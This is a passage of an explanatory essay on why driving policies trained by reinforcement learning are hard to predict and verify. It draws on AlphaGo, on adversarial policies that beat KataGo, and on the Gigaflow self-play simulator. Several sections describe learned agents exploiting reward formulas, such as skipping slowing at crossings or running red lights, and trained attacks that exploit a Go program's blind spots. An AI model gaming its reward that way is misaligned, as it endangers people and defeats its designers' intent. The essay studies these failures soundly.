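# Why driving behaviour learned by reinforcement is hard to predict and hard to verify

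## How a car learns to drive, and what it means to verify it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that it takes high-scoring actions more often. The method became widely known through game-playing programs, especially AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Several companies now use it to train the software that drives cars and trucks. Because nobody writes down how such a car should behave in each situation, it is hard to predict what the car will do, or to verify before it carries passengers that it will drive acceptably.

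*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, separates choosing a destination and route from driving in real time. Real-time driving consists of perceiving the scene, planning a movement, and controlling steering and speed. Older self-driving designs use a separate program for each step. In end-to-end driving, one neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or a steering command. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for these weights. Engineers use the word "policy" for the function, usually a neural network, that maps what the car senses to what it does next.

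### Rules, imitation and reward

A car is approaching a zebra crossing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The crossing is 30 metres ahead, and a person is standing on the kerb. Engineers can give the car a policy for this situation in three ways.

Engineers can write a rule that the car must slow to 5 metres per second if a person stands within two metres of the crossing. Anyone who reads the rule can see what the car will do, and a careful reader can see what the rule leaves out, such as a person behind a parked van or a child on a scooter four metres away. Each omission calls for another rule. Vijay Badrinarayanan, vice-president of AI at the London company Wayve, says in TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026) that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" when something hard to predict happens. Wayve sells the alternative, so he has an interest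 in saying this, but listing every case in advance is difficult.

Imitation learning does not need the list. Engineers record people driving past many crossings, show the network each recorded moment, compare its output with what the human did, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. The result can be no better than the recordings. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) describes most end-to-end systems as limited by the quality and coverage of human driving logs.

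A subtler weakness is that the comparison runs open loop, meaning the recorded scene unfolds the same way whatever the network outputs. On the road the car drives in a closed loop, where each action changes what it meets next. If the copy brakes slightly later than the humans did, it reaches the crossing faster than any recorded driver. It has no example of that situation, so its next output is likely to be worse. *OPTED* (2026), a paper on repairing such policies, describes errors that compound until the car is in states the demonstrations barely cover. A partial cure called DAgger runs the current policy, asks an expert what the right action would have been in each state the policy reached, adds those answers to the training set and trains again. This is still imitation, but the added examples come from states the learner itself reaches.

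Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's answer with a score. Suppose the policy can either hold speed or slow down at the crossing, and the reward function deducts 1 point for every second of travel and 1,000 points for hitting someone. In the simulator, once in every 1,000 passes, the person steps out too late for a car at full speed to stop, but a slowed car always stops in time. Slowing down adds two seconds, so it loses 2 points, while holding speed loses an average of 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 point. Training pushes the policy towards the higher expected score, so the car learns to drive past people on the kerb without slowing. With a penalty of 10,000, holding speed loses an average of 10 points and the car learns to slow down. The behaviour changes at a penalty of 2,000, a threshold that isn't written anywhere in the program.

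The policy's weights start at random values, so the first passes are erratic. The simulator runs a pass and logs the situations, actions and rewards. The algorithm adds up the rewards that followed each action, usually as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a better total than usual more probable, and the simulator runs the updated policy. Wang uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard version of this method that limits how far any single update can move the policy.

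When important events are rare, the training loop needs a lot of experience. If a collision happens once in 1,000 passes, the first few hundred passes will probably contain none, and until one occurs, holding speed looks like the better choice. According to *OPTED*, reinforcement learning typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction than training on labelled examples. This need explains the emphasis on fast simulators. Snyder (2026), in *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time*, describes one at General Motors, called Boxworld, that simulates 1,000 km of driving per second of processor time. It reaches that speed by keeping positions, velocities and traffic rules but leaving out things like puddles and potholes, so a policy trained only in Boxworld has no experience of them.

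Reinforcement learning produces driving behaviour that nobody demonstrated or programmed. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated drivers that practise against one another, a technique called self-play. They learn to yield to merging vehicles and wait for clearer gaps, although the company never coded politeness into them. A company can be pleased with this result and still not know what else the same training produced.

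### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call a learned driver unpredictable may mean that it acts at random, that its designers did not anticipate something it did, that nobody can work out what it will do by reading its code or weights, or that nobody knows how often it fails. Arguments about self-driving cars often switch between these meanings, although one can be true without the others. For example, a fair die is random, but we know how often it will show a six.

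Randomness is the easiest to deal with. Training depends on it, because a policy that never varied its actions would never come across better ones. Once training ends, engineers can usually switch it off by having the car always take the action the network rates highest. Some planners still use it, though. Alpamayo 2 Super, an open driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA, generates paths by diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it. One of the scores NVIDIA reports is based on the best of six paths for the same scene.

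Opacity is harder to fix. A trained observer can understand a typical algorithm by examining its code, as ITF points out, whereas learned algorithms tend to become less interpretable as they perform better. Publishing the code does not necessarily help, because even the designer may be unable to explain a particular decision from it.

A network with no randomness can still be unpredictable. In the crossing example, with the penalty at 10,000, suppose the simulator contains two kinds of pedestrian. People walking towards the road sometimes cross, and people standing still never do. Slowing for someone standing still wastes two seconds, so training produces a policy that slows for walkers and holds its speed past everyone else. The engineers then freeze the weights and switch off the random choice of actions. If they show this network a child standing on the kerb a million times, it will hold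 its speed every time.

The designers had raised the penalty to make the car careful near crossings, and they did not anticipate this habit. They could not have found it by inspecting the network, because the network consists of millions of numbers and no single number represents a motionless child. They also cannot say how often the habit will end in a collision, because that depends on how often children who are standing still run into the road where the car will operate, and that frequency was zero in their simulator. A tester could have exposed the habit in an afternoon, but only after thinking of the case. ITF considers it almost impossible to assemble a data set that includes every situation a vehicle will face, and it warns of harmful decisions that no normal human driver would make and whose causes may never be found.

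Because the network is deterministic, investigators can replay its inputs after a crash and reproduce what it did, provided the car logged them. Determinism helps little with prediction, since two drives down the same street never produce identical camera images, and nobody can tell from the weights which small differences will change the output.

### Formal verification, validation and certification

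These terms describe three different activities, and a car can pass one and fail another.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must or must not do, for every input in a defined set. A car at speed v that has to stop within distance d needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d. At 10 metres per second and 30 metres, that is about 1.7 metres per second squared, a gentle stop. A specification for the crossing might therefore require the policy to command a deceleration of at least v²/2d whenever a person is on the crossing, for every speed up to 15 metres per second and every distance between 20 and 60 metres. A proof would cover all of these infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, which testing cannot do.

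The proof would apply only within those ranges. It would also assume that the inputs are correct. If the camera system misses the person, the car drives on even though the theorem remains true. For an end-to-end network, the input is a grid of pixel values, and nobody has an exact definition of the set of images that show a person on a crossing, so mathematicians have no precise statement to prove.

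Validation means gathering evidence that the system does what people need in the real world. For automated vehicles, ITF lists simulation, tests in controlled environments and tests in real traffic. A car that meets the braking specification could still fail validation because it also stops for everyone who pauses near a kerb to chat, and is eventually hit from behind. To call that a failure, evaluators need some view of how many needless stops are too many. The broadest standard available is what ITF calls positive risk balance, the proposition that a computer driver should be no less safe than a human one. That proposition leaves open which human, on which roads and in what weather. ITF finds that simple comparisons between automated and human-driven vehicles cause practical difficulties in certification, and it asks for like-for-like comparisons that also track who bears the risk.

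Certification is a formal decision that a vehicle meets set requirements, made by an authority or by the maker under the authority's rules. The decision may rest on proofs, test results, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certification can't make up for flaws in the requirements. If they don't mention people who stand still at crossings, the car in the example could be validly certified.

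### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

Engineers check ordinary software with a much less ambitious method, called simple verification here, which works well enough that they rely on it for brakes and engines. Suppose requirement 41 reads: within 30 metres of a crossing, if a person stands within two metres of it, the software shall limit speed to 5 metres per second. A programmer writes a function for it and labels the function 41. A reviewer compares the function with the requirement. A tester places a simulated person at 1.9 metres and at 2.1, and the car at 29 metres and at 31, while a tool confirms that the tests have run every line and every branch. Every line can also be traced back to a requirement, so the program should contain nothing that wasn't asked for.

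This gives good grounds, by steps that a person can follow, for believing that the program meets the document's requirements. It doesn't prove that the car is safe, because requirement 41 may be unwise and reviewers miss things.

Code review and coverage testing reveal little about how a learned policy will drive, because its behaviour depends on the weights. The code that runs the network may be only a few hundred lines that multiply and add arrays of numbers. A reviewer can check every line and find it correct, but the same code would be just as correct if the car drove into every pedestrian it met. Requirement 41 can't be traced to any particular place in the weights. A single camera frame runs practically every line of code, so the first test achieves full coverage without showing whether the car drives safely.

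Engineers can still test a network by putting a car 29 metres from a crossing and watching, but they no longer have a reason to trust the cases between tests. The tester of the hand-written rule picks 1.9 and 2.1 metres because the code shows that the behaviour changes at 2 metres and nowhere else. A network's behaviour may change at 2 metres, at dusk, or when the person wears a hat, and nothing in the code marks these changes. A programmer can repair one function without changing the others, but retraining a network to fix a fault may change all its weights, so test results from the old version may not hold for the new one.

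Tracing requirements to the reward function does not repair the chain, even though the reward function is ordinary code that people can read and review. In the crossing example, deducting 1,000 points for a collision correctly implemented "penalise collisions", yet training produced a car that did not slow down. A reward function only deducts points for an act that a requirement would forbid, and the trained policy also depends on every other reward and penalty and on everything in the simulator. People in the industry are still working out how to write reward functions. Snyder lists among the open questions how close one can get to human-like driving by writing down a reward function, and *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a job advertisement from the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, includes designing rewards for complex driving behaviour among the duties.

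### Who trains drivers this way

Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues note in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that planning software for self-driving cars has traditionally been either rule-based or trained by imitation. By late 2026, many companies say they use reinforcement learning, though some reveal much more than others.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that sells driverless rides in about a dozen cities, gives the fullest account of training with reinforcement learning. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) briefly states that training for version 14.3 of FSD (Supervised), the company's driving system for cars with an attentive human at the wheel, included an upgraded reinforcement learning stage intended to handle rare cases better. The release notes for a June version, copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), say the same. The Chinese robotaxi operator Pony.ai describes its whole training system,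 PonyWorld, as a reinforcement learning system that it has been building since 2020. *The Evolution of Pony.ai’s World Model* claims that by 2026 this approach had become the consensus in both the United States and China. Pony.ai benefits from being seen as early, so this claim deserves some caution, but the trend toward reinforcement learning is hard to dispute.

PlusAI trains its truck-driving system partly on traffic generated by self-play, and deliberately makes that traffic worse, for instance by having 60% of the simulated drivers change lanes at the same moment. General Motors describes its work as research towards fully autonomous cars. NVIDIA, which supplies other developers, used reinforcement learning in the last phase of training Alpamayo 2 Super and publishes tools for doing the same to other models. The evidence for Mobileye is secondhand. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social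 Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* quotes the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, on a decision-making component that uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to learn how one car's choice affects others. Wayve also began with reinforcement learning. In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalls a first demonstration in which a car learned to drive in a day from camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver.

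Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* divides the company's system into a driver, a simulator and a critic. The driver plans the car's path, and the simulator produces traffic that reacts to the car. The critic evaluates driving in simulation and in the logs of real trips, checking for problems ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Waymo adapts one large model, its Foundation Model, to each of the three roles. These versions are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce what the large "teachers" do, a technique called distillation.

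Training then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the driver practises in the simulator and receives rewards and penalties for its actions. This is reinforcement learning, as in the crossing example, on an enormous scale. In the outer loop, the critic flags poor driving in the fleet's road records, Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did, and these become training data. The revised driver goes back through the simulator, where the critic checks whether the fault has gone. Waymo releases it only after what it calls its safety framework has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk. This is the standard for the whole process, so much depends on what the company means by "unreasonable".

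Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) justifies using a separate critic by citing the risk that the driver would otherwise be "grading its own homework". That is a good reason to separate them, but the driver, simulator and critic all descend from the same Foundation Model. A misconception in that model, for example about how people behave at kerbs, could pass into all three, and the critic would then approve a habit it should catch. Real road miles are the least exposed to this problem because the pedestrians in them do not come from Waymo's model.

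Reinforcement learning is therefore one part of how these systems are built. PlusAI starts from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving, adds self-play, and screens the resulting plans with hand-specified constraints such as collision checks. NVIDIA describes reinforcement learning as a way to improve a policy that has already learned from recordings. Tesla calls it a "stage", which implies there are others. Waymo long relied on manual driving data, and it told Reuters, in the story TimesLIVE carried, that end-to-end models are not enough to guarantee safety at scale. It still uses coded rules and maps, and a separate onboard layer checks each path the driving software proposes.

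Distillation complicates matters further because the network in the car may never have been trained on rewards itself. At General Motors, a policy trained in Boxworld acts as the teacher, and a student that works from realistic sensor data learns by copying it. Snyder reports that 30 minutes of copying can capture the equivalent of 12 hours of reinforcement learning. Wang's camera-only planner similarly learns from a reinforcement-trained teacher. Even a complete proof about the teacher would not show how faithfully the student, which drives the car, had copied it.

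## What the 2016 Go match and later attacks on Go programs show

Like the makers of a learned driver, the makers of a Go program cannot tell from its weights what it will do. But Go is much easier to study, because its rules are exact, every game leaves a complete record, and anyone can download a superhuman program and try to break it. The best-known games were played in Seoul in March 2016, when AlphaGo, built by the Google laboratory DeepMind, won four of five against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo's mistake in game 4 is more relevant to safety than its strange but successful move in game 2, though the move gets more attention and people still cite it when they argue about unpredictable machines.

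### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two neural networks and a search to narrow down the continuations it had to examine.

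The policy network proposes moves by giving every legal move in a board position a probability. DeepMind trained it to imitate expert moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions kept out of training, the move it rated most probable matched the expert's 57% of the time.

The value network takes in a position and estimates who will win. When trained on human games, it memorised their results, so DeepMind used self-play instead. Engineers copied the policy network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward before the game ended. It soon beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind then had the improved copy play itself, took one position from each of 30 million games, and trained the value network to predict the winner. Silver, Schrittwieser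 and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, for the version that played Lee, the engineers instead used fast games played by the whole AlphaGo program and repeated the procedure several times.

A tree search combines the two networks. It simulates many continuations from the current board, and at each step it follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game that a cruder policy plays to the end. It then updates Q for every move along the path. When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move the search has tried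 most often.

The P in this formula comes from the network trained on human games. AlphaGo played worse when P came from the stronger network trained by reinforcement. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Human games therefore determine which moves the search tries first, and self-play shapes how the program evaluates the resulting positions.

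The search can still come to favour a move with a small P. Suppose the policy network gives an obvious move a probability of 0.4 and an odd one 0.0001. The obvious move's bonus falls to the level of the untried odd move's only after the search has visited the obvious move 3,999 times, since 0.4/4,000 = 0.0001. If the search then tries the odd move and the evaluations are good, the move's Q rises and the search visits it more often.

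### Move 37

AlphaGo played black in game 2. Lee was out smoking when Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer who placed AlphaGo's stones, played move 37. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. The white stone was on the fourth line from the edge and AlphaGo's was on the fifth, and players hardly ever make a shoulder hit that far from the edge. One commentator checked his screens in case there had been an error. Lee came back, thought for more than 12 minutes, and eventually lost the game.

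Nearly every account of AlphaGo's move 37 gives it odds of 1 in 10,000, but the accounts differ on what those odds describe. Google DeepMind's history page, *AlphaGo*, gives them as the move's chance "of being used", as if AlphaGo had almost played something else. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) says 1 in 10,000 human players would choose the move. The best source is the team member who looked the number up. In the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017), transcribed by Coconote, he recalls having "a poke around" in the program and finding a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human player would have played the move. The transcript doesn't name speakers, but IT Brew attributes his next remark, that the program "went beyond its human guide", to David Silver, who led the project. Google described the number the same way just after the match.

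Given how AlphaGo works, the one-in-10,000 figure is almost certainly P, the output of the policy network trained on human games. It is that network's estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not the result of a survey of players. A network that often predicts the expert's move correctly may still be inaccurate about very rare moves. The figure also does not measure how likely AlphaGo was to play the move, because AlphaGo plays the move its search has tried most, and by the end of the search that was this one.

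The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) argues that only a very high Q (the move's estimated value) could have outweighed such a low P (the estimated probability that a human would play it), and that the high Q must have come from self-play. It also argues that the move was not inevitable, because training involved many random choices and a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have learned to value it.

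Yet the move does not look like a fluke. KataGo, a later program that also learned by self-play, analysed the game for AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). It would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move. The move that astonished professionals was fairly ordinary for a strong program. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive and writes that the stone was in exactly the right place a hundred or so moves later. KataGo's analysis is better evidence that the move was good, because Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and move 37 has become part of how the company presents itself.

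### Move 79

Lee had lost the first three games and played white in game 4. AlphaGo led through the first half. At move 78 Lee wedged a stone between black stones in the centre, and AlphaGo made a mistake in reply at move 79. According to internal readings that Hassabis posted on Twitter during the game, quoted by NPR (2016), the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79. This estimate "dived" at move 87, after AlphaGo had made three more moves based on it. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

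AlphaGo's 70% forecast was arguably an error because it did not change after the position had turned against the program. The loss alone doesn't show an error, since a side with a 70% chance of winning should lose three times in ten. Lee's wedge may not have worked against the right reply. In a forum thread opened by apetresc (2016), *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a strong amateur reported that two commentators could not make it work if Black answered correctly. According to an encyclopedia article reproduced by O'Reilly, Huang told a Dutch university audience that June that DeepMind had fixed the weakness and that the repaired program would keep Black's lead after move 78.

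P probably explains part of this too. In the documentary, someone on the team reads out the probability that the policy network had given Lee's wedge, which was 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. The search gives such a move a tiny bonus and hardly explores it, so AlphaGo would have examined few continuations containing the wedge before Lee played it. But after he played it, the search started from a position that included the wedge and still produced a bad reply, so the program must also have misjudged what came next.

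AlphaGo's obviously bad moves began only when its estimated chance of winning fell. Kierulf, who writes Go software, points out in *Wishful Thinking* that the program maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. He picks out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute. The program had no sound way left to win, so it played moves that would succeed only if Lee failed to answer them.

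Judging AlphaGo by how odd its moves looked would have flagged move 37, which was good, while relying on its estimated chance of winning would have missed the mistake at move 79. DeepMind's engineers were not strong enough players to judge the moves themselves. One of them recalls in the film that the team believed throughout game 5 that AlphaGo had misread the board, but it won the game.

### Tapson's argument

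Three days after the match ended, Jonathan Tapson of Western Sydney University drew a general warning from it in *Google's Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable* (Tapson, 2016). He writes that a program that plays millions of games against itself will explore the entire space of moves and strategies in a way that humans never would. He adds that we have no insight into the methods it will derive from this, and that we learn how narrow our own view was only when it does something like move 37.

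Tapson sees more room for surprise outside games. A stock-trading program would rediscover every known way of raising returns and find some unknown ones. Many known ways are illegal price manipulation, and some of the new ones might be just as unethical. Its owners could not forbid a method they had never heard of. He concludes that it is "farcical" to expect to predict or manage the worst-case behaviour of such systems when we can't imagine their probable behaviour. He mentions cars only once, as machines that already have fewer accidents than human drivers.

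The claim about exploration is false as stated, and the problem is worse than it implies, because self-play covers only a tiny fraction of Go. The game has around 10^170 possible board positions. AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games, trained on 29 million games of at most 722 moves each, or about 20 billion positions at most. The moves the program tends to choose determine which positions it reaches. Tapson worried about clever methods in places where people had never looked. Self-play also leaves positions that the program has never encountered, and nothing in its training corrects what it would do in them.

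People could not have listed AlphaGo's methods beforehand, but they may still have been able to limit its worst behaviour. DeepMind gives AlphaGo Zero the set of legal moves in every position, so the program cannot put a stone on an occupied point, however it was trained. Nobody had to foresee its strategy to guarantee that. The owners of Tapson's trading program could likewise cap the size of its orders without understanding any of them. But this kind of limit needs an exact definition of what to rule out, and "price manipulation" has only a partial one, so a limit of this kind could not fully prevent it.

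He also does not distinguish between predicting what a system will do and predicting the outcome. The difference between two Go players' Elo ratings can be converted into each player's chance of winning. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* gives a player rated 200 points below an opponent a 25% chance. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 and the version that beat Lee rated 3,739. By the standard formula, the weaker program would win about one game in 4,100. An earlier, smaller AlphaGo Zero had beaten that version 100–0. Anyone who could reliably predict AlphaGo Zero's moves could play as well as it does, but an observer who could not predict any of them could still have predicted with great confidence that it would win.

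So a system's results can be very predictable even when its actions are not. The results matter more to a passenger. If there were good grounds for expecting a car to arrive without hurting anyone, it would not matter that nobody could foresee when it would change lanes.

Those grounds are much easier to get in Go than in driving. The rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can compute exactly what position each move leads to. Every finished game has a result that both players accept. A car sees only part of a street and has no complete list of what the cyclist ahead may do next. Its trips also don't end in a clear win or loss, since a car may arrive on time but frighten pedestrians on the way. Driving also requires a much lower failure rate than Go. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against one of the best players alive, and people rightly called the match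 a triumph.

Even in Go, a program's rating predicts its results only against opponents like those it was rated against. KataGo's rating later proved a bad predictor of its results against opponents trained to beat it.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo has been available since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts use it to practise and to analyse games. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly and rewarding it for winning. In a game, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player, but it could run KataGo's network on any position while choosing its moves. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger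 ones as the adversary improved.

The earliest successful attack relied on what looks like a technicality. The adversary led KataGo to pass too soon, then ended the game while ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. KataGo lost 99.9% of these games when playing without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

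Repeating the attack on the repaired program revealed a more serious weakness. The new adversary builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it, forming a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't, and the adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

KataGo's search is measured in visits, the number of simulated continuations per move. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than any human, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at 10 million. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, and a car has a fraction of a second to decide.

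The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Ratings can't represent these results, because they put all players in one order. Anyone who predicted the adversary's games against KataGo from each program's results against people would have got almost all of them wrong.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gave no useful warning. For most of a losing game, its value network typically put that chance above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. This was a clearer case of AlphaGo's failure at move 79, and researchers could produce it at will. The same training produces both the estimate and the moves, so a kind of position that training covered poorly can make both wrong.

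People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to play its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they were running at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the same idea to beat other programs.

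Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before, although strong players had used KataGo intensively for years. Ordinary opponents try to play well, which rarely produces the shape that KataGo misreads. A long clean record in ordinary use therefore doesn't prove that a learned system has no gross faults. Researchers have built similar searches for failures in driving systems.

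These win rates do not indicate how often cars would fail. The adversary optimised every move to defeat one particular network, which pedestrians do not do, and a weakness that never comes up in traffic may do no harm. The experiment shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still fail at something an amateur would get right, but it does not show how often such failures would occur without an adversary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

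### Why three defences failed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, quickly changed its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games began from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the retrained program, playing without any search, won 94.1% of its games against the original adversary, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. After the researchers trained it further against the new KataGo, the adversary started winning again with a slightly different ring.

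Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up by systematically testing three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Go should be a good place to look for a robust program, because Go programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the known weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner. The table shows how adversaries fared against KataGo after extra training.

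| Defence | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring and gift positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
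| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | New adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |

Wu's method was to add training positions. The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 one and never lost to the original adversary, but new adversaries beat it. One of them used an unrelated trick, which *Beyond the Board* (2024) calls the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a spot where it then needs to capture one back. Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, and this rule blocks the recapture. The adversary uses the delay to revive a group of stones that had been effectively dead. KataGo trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. In February 2024, Wu added examples of the gift attack and of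 the latest ring to the training positions. By May 2024 the researchers could test a network trained on both, and an adversary that built a bigger, oblong ring won most of its games against it.

Tseng and colleagues then automated the contest over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the current adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, though rarely in 100% of games, and it kept beating the earlier adversaries. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

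The more telling test used an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original attacker and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. Its training used less than 5% of the computing that went into the KataGo version it beat. In an online discussion of *Beyond the board*, Wu confirmed that this adversary was still attacking a cyclic group, or ring.

The defences therefore failed to generalise. To a person the rings are all alike, so someone who has lost to one knows what to watch for in the next. KataGo was trained on many thousands of examples and learned to handle those shapes and sizes without learning that a ring of stones can be captured. The hand-written rule against early passing worked completely because a programmer could state the fault exactly. There was no such rule for the ring, so the defence had to rely on more examples.

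Extra training made the later programs harder to beat when they search deeply, and adversaries need more computing to beat them. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more of the same training could make an attack require too much computing to be practical. The latest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well a current KataGo would resist attack.

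The third defence was a different kind of network. Go programs had generally used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board and so might struggle to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached professional strength but also lost to ring attacks.

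With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works in all those games. They guessed this by elimination and have not shown it directly. If they are right, driving programs that practise among copies of themselves could develop similar weaknesses. PlusAI's deliberately bad simulated traffic adds variety to that practice, but, like Wu's extra positions, it consists of situations somebody had already thought of.

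## Simulation experiments in which cars learned to drive from rewards

Self-play made KataGo superhuman at Go but left it with a fault that years of ordinary play did not expose. Researchers have used the same method to train simulated drivers. Some of these drivers learn manoeuvres that nobody taught them, and some collect reward in ways that their designers did not foresee and would have ruled out.

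### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and one neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in all of them. The network's input is lists of numbers rather than camera images. The numbers describe nearby lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the position, size and speed of the nearest road users. The network learns without any examples of human driving. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

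An agent earns 1 point for each waypoint or destination it reaches. If it collides, it loses up to 3 points plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. It also loses up to 3 points for leaving the road and up to 1 for crossing a stop line at a red light. Much smaller terms reward steady progress along the middle of the lane and penalise harsh acceleration, reversing and time spent moving.

In each episode the simulator draws most of these weights at random for every agent. Each agent receives its own weights as an input, but not those of other agents. Agents therefore differ widely in how strongly they avoid collisions, and they can't tell by looking which others are careless, so they do better by driving defensively. The simulator also makes up to 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake hard for no reason. After training, engineers can set the weights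 themselves to make the same network drive cautiously or aggressively.

The designers also had to adjust the simulated world to keep agents from learning bad habits from the reward. Gigaflow multiplies future rewards by 0.999 for every step of 0.3 seconds, so waiting reduces their value. Suppose an agent expects to earn 4 more points and would lose 0.5 for running a red light. If it waited for a minute, it would lose about 0.7 points, so it would do better to run the light when the junction is clear. If it waited for ten seconds, it would lose only 0.13. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore capped red lights at ten seconds during training, and they report that the trained drivers still wait at much longer ones.

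The agents learned to merge alternately in heavy traffic, turn left across oncoming cars and drive through crowded roundabouts, although nobody had programmed or demonstrated any manoeuvre. When an obstruction appeared 156 metres ahead, the trained agent chose another route. A small vehicle made a U-turn where a longer one made a three-point turn.

Some of these skills appeared late in training, so early tests would have badly underestimated the method. In one test, a blockage forced several motorway lanes into one. Agents starting in the farthest lane merged only some of the time after about 3 million km of training, but all of them merged reliably after 90 million km. Joining three streams of traffic at a road closure took the full 1.6 billion km.

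### Scores on outside benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues froze the network and tested it on three benchmarks. CARLA is a driving simulator with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax start from scenes recorded on real roads and use simple formulas to drive most of the surrounding cars. The Gigaflow network had trained on distorted copies of CARLA's maps, but not on the recorded scenes.

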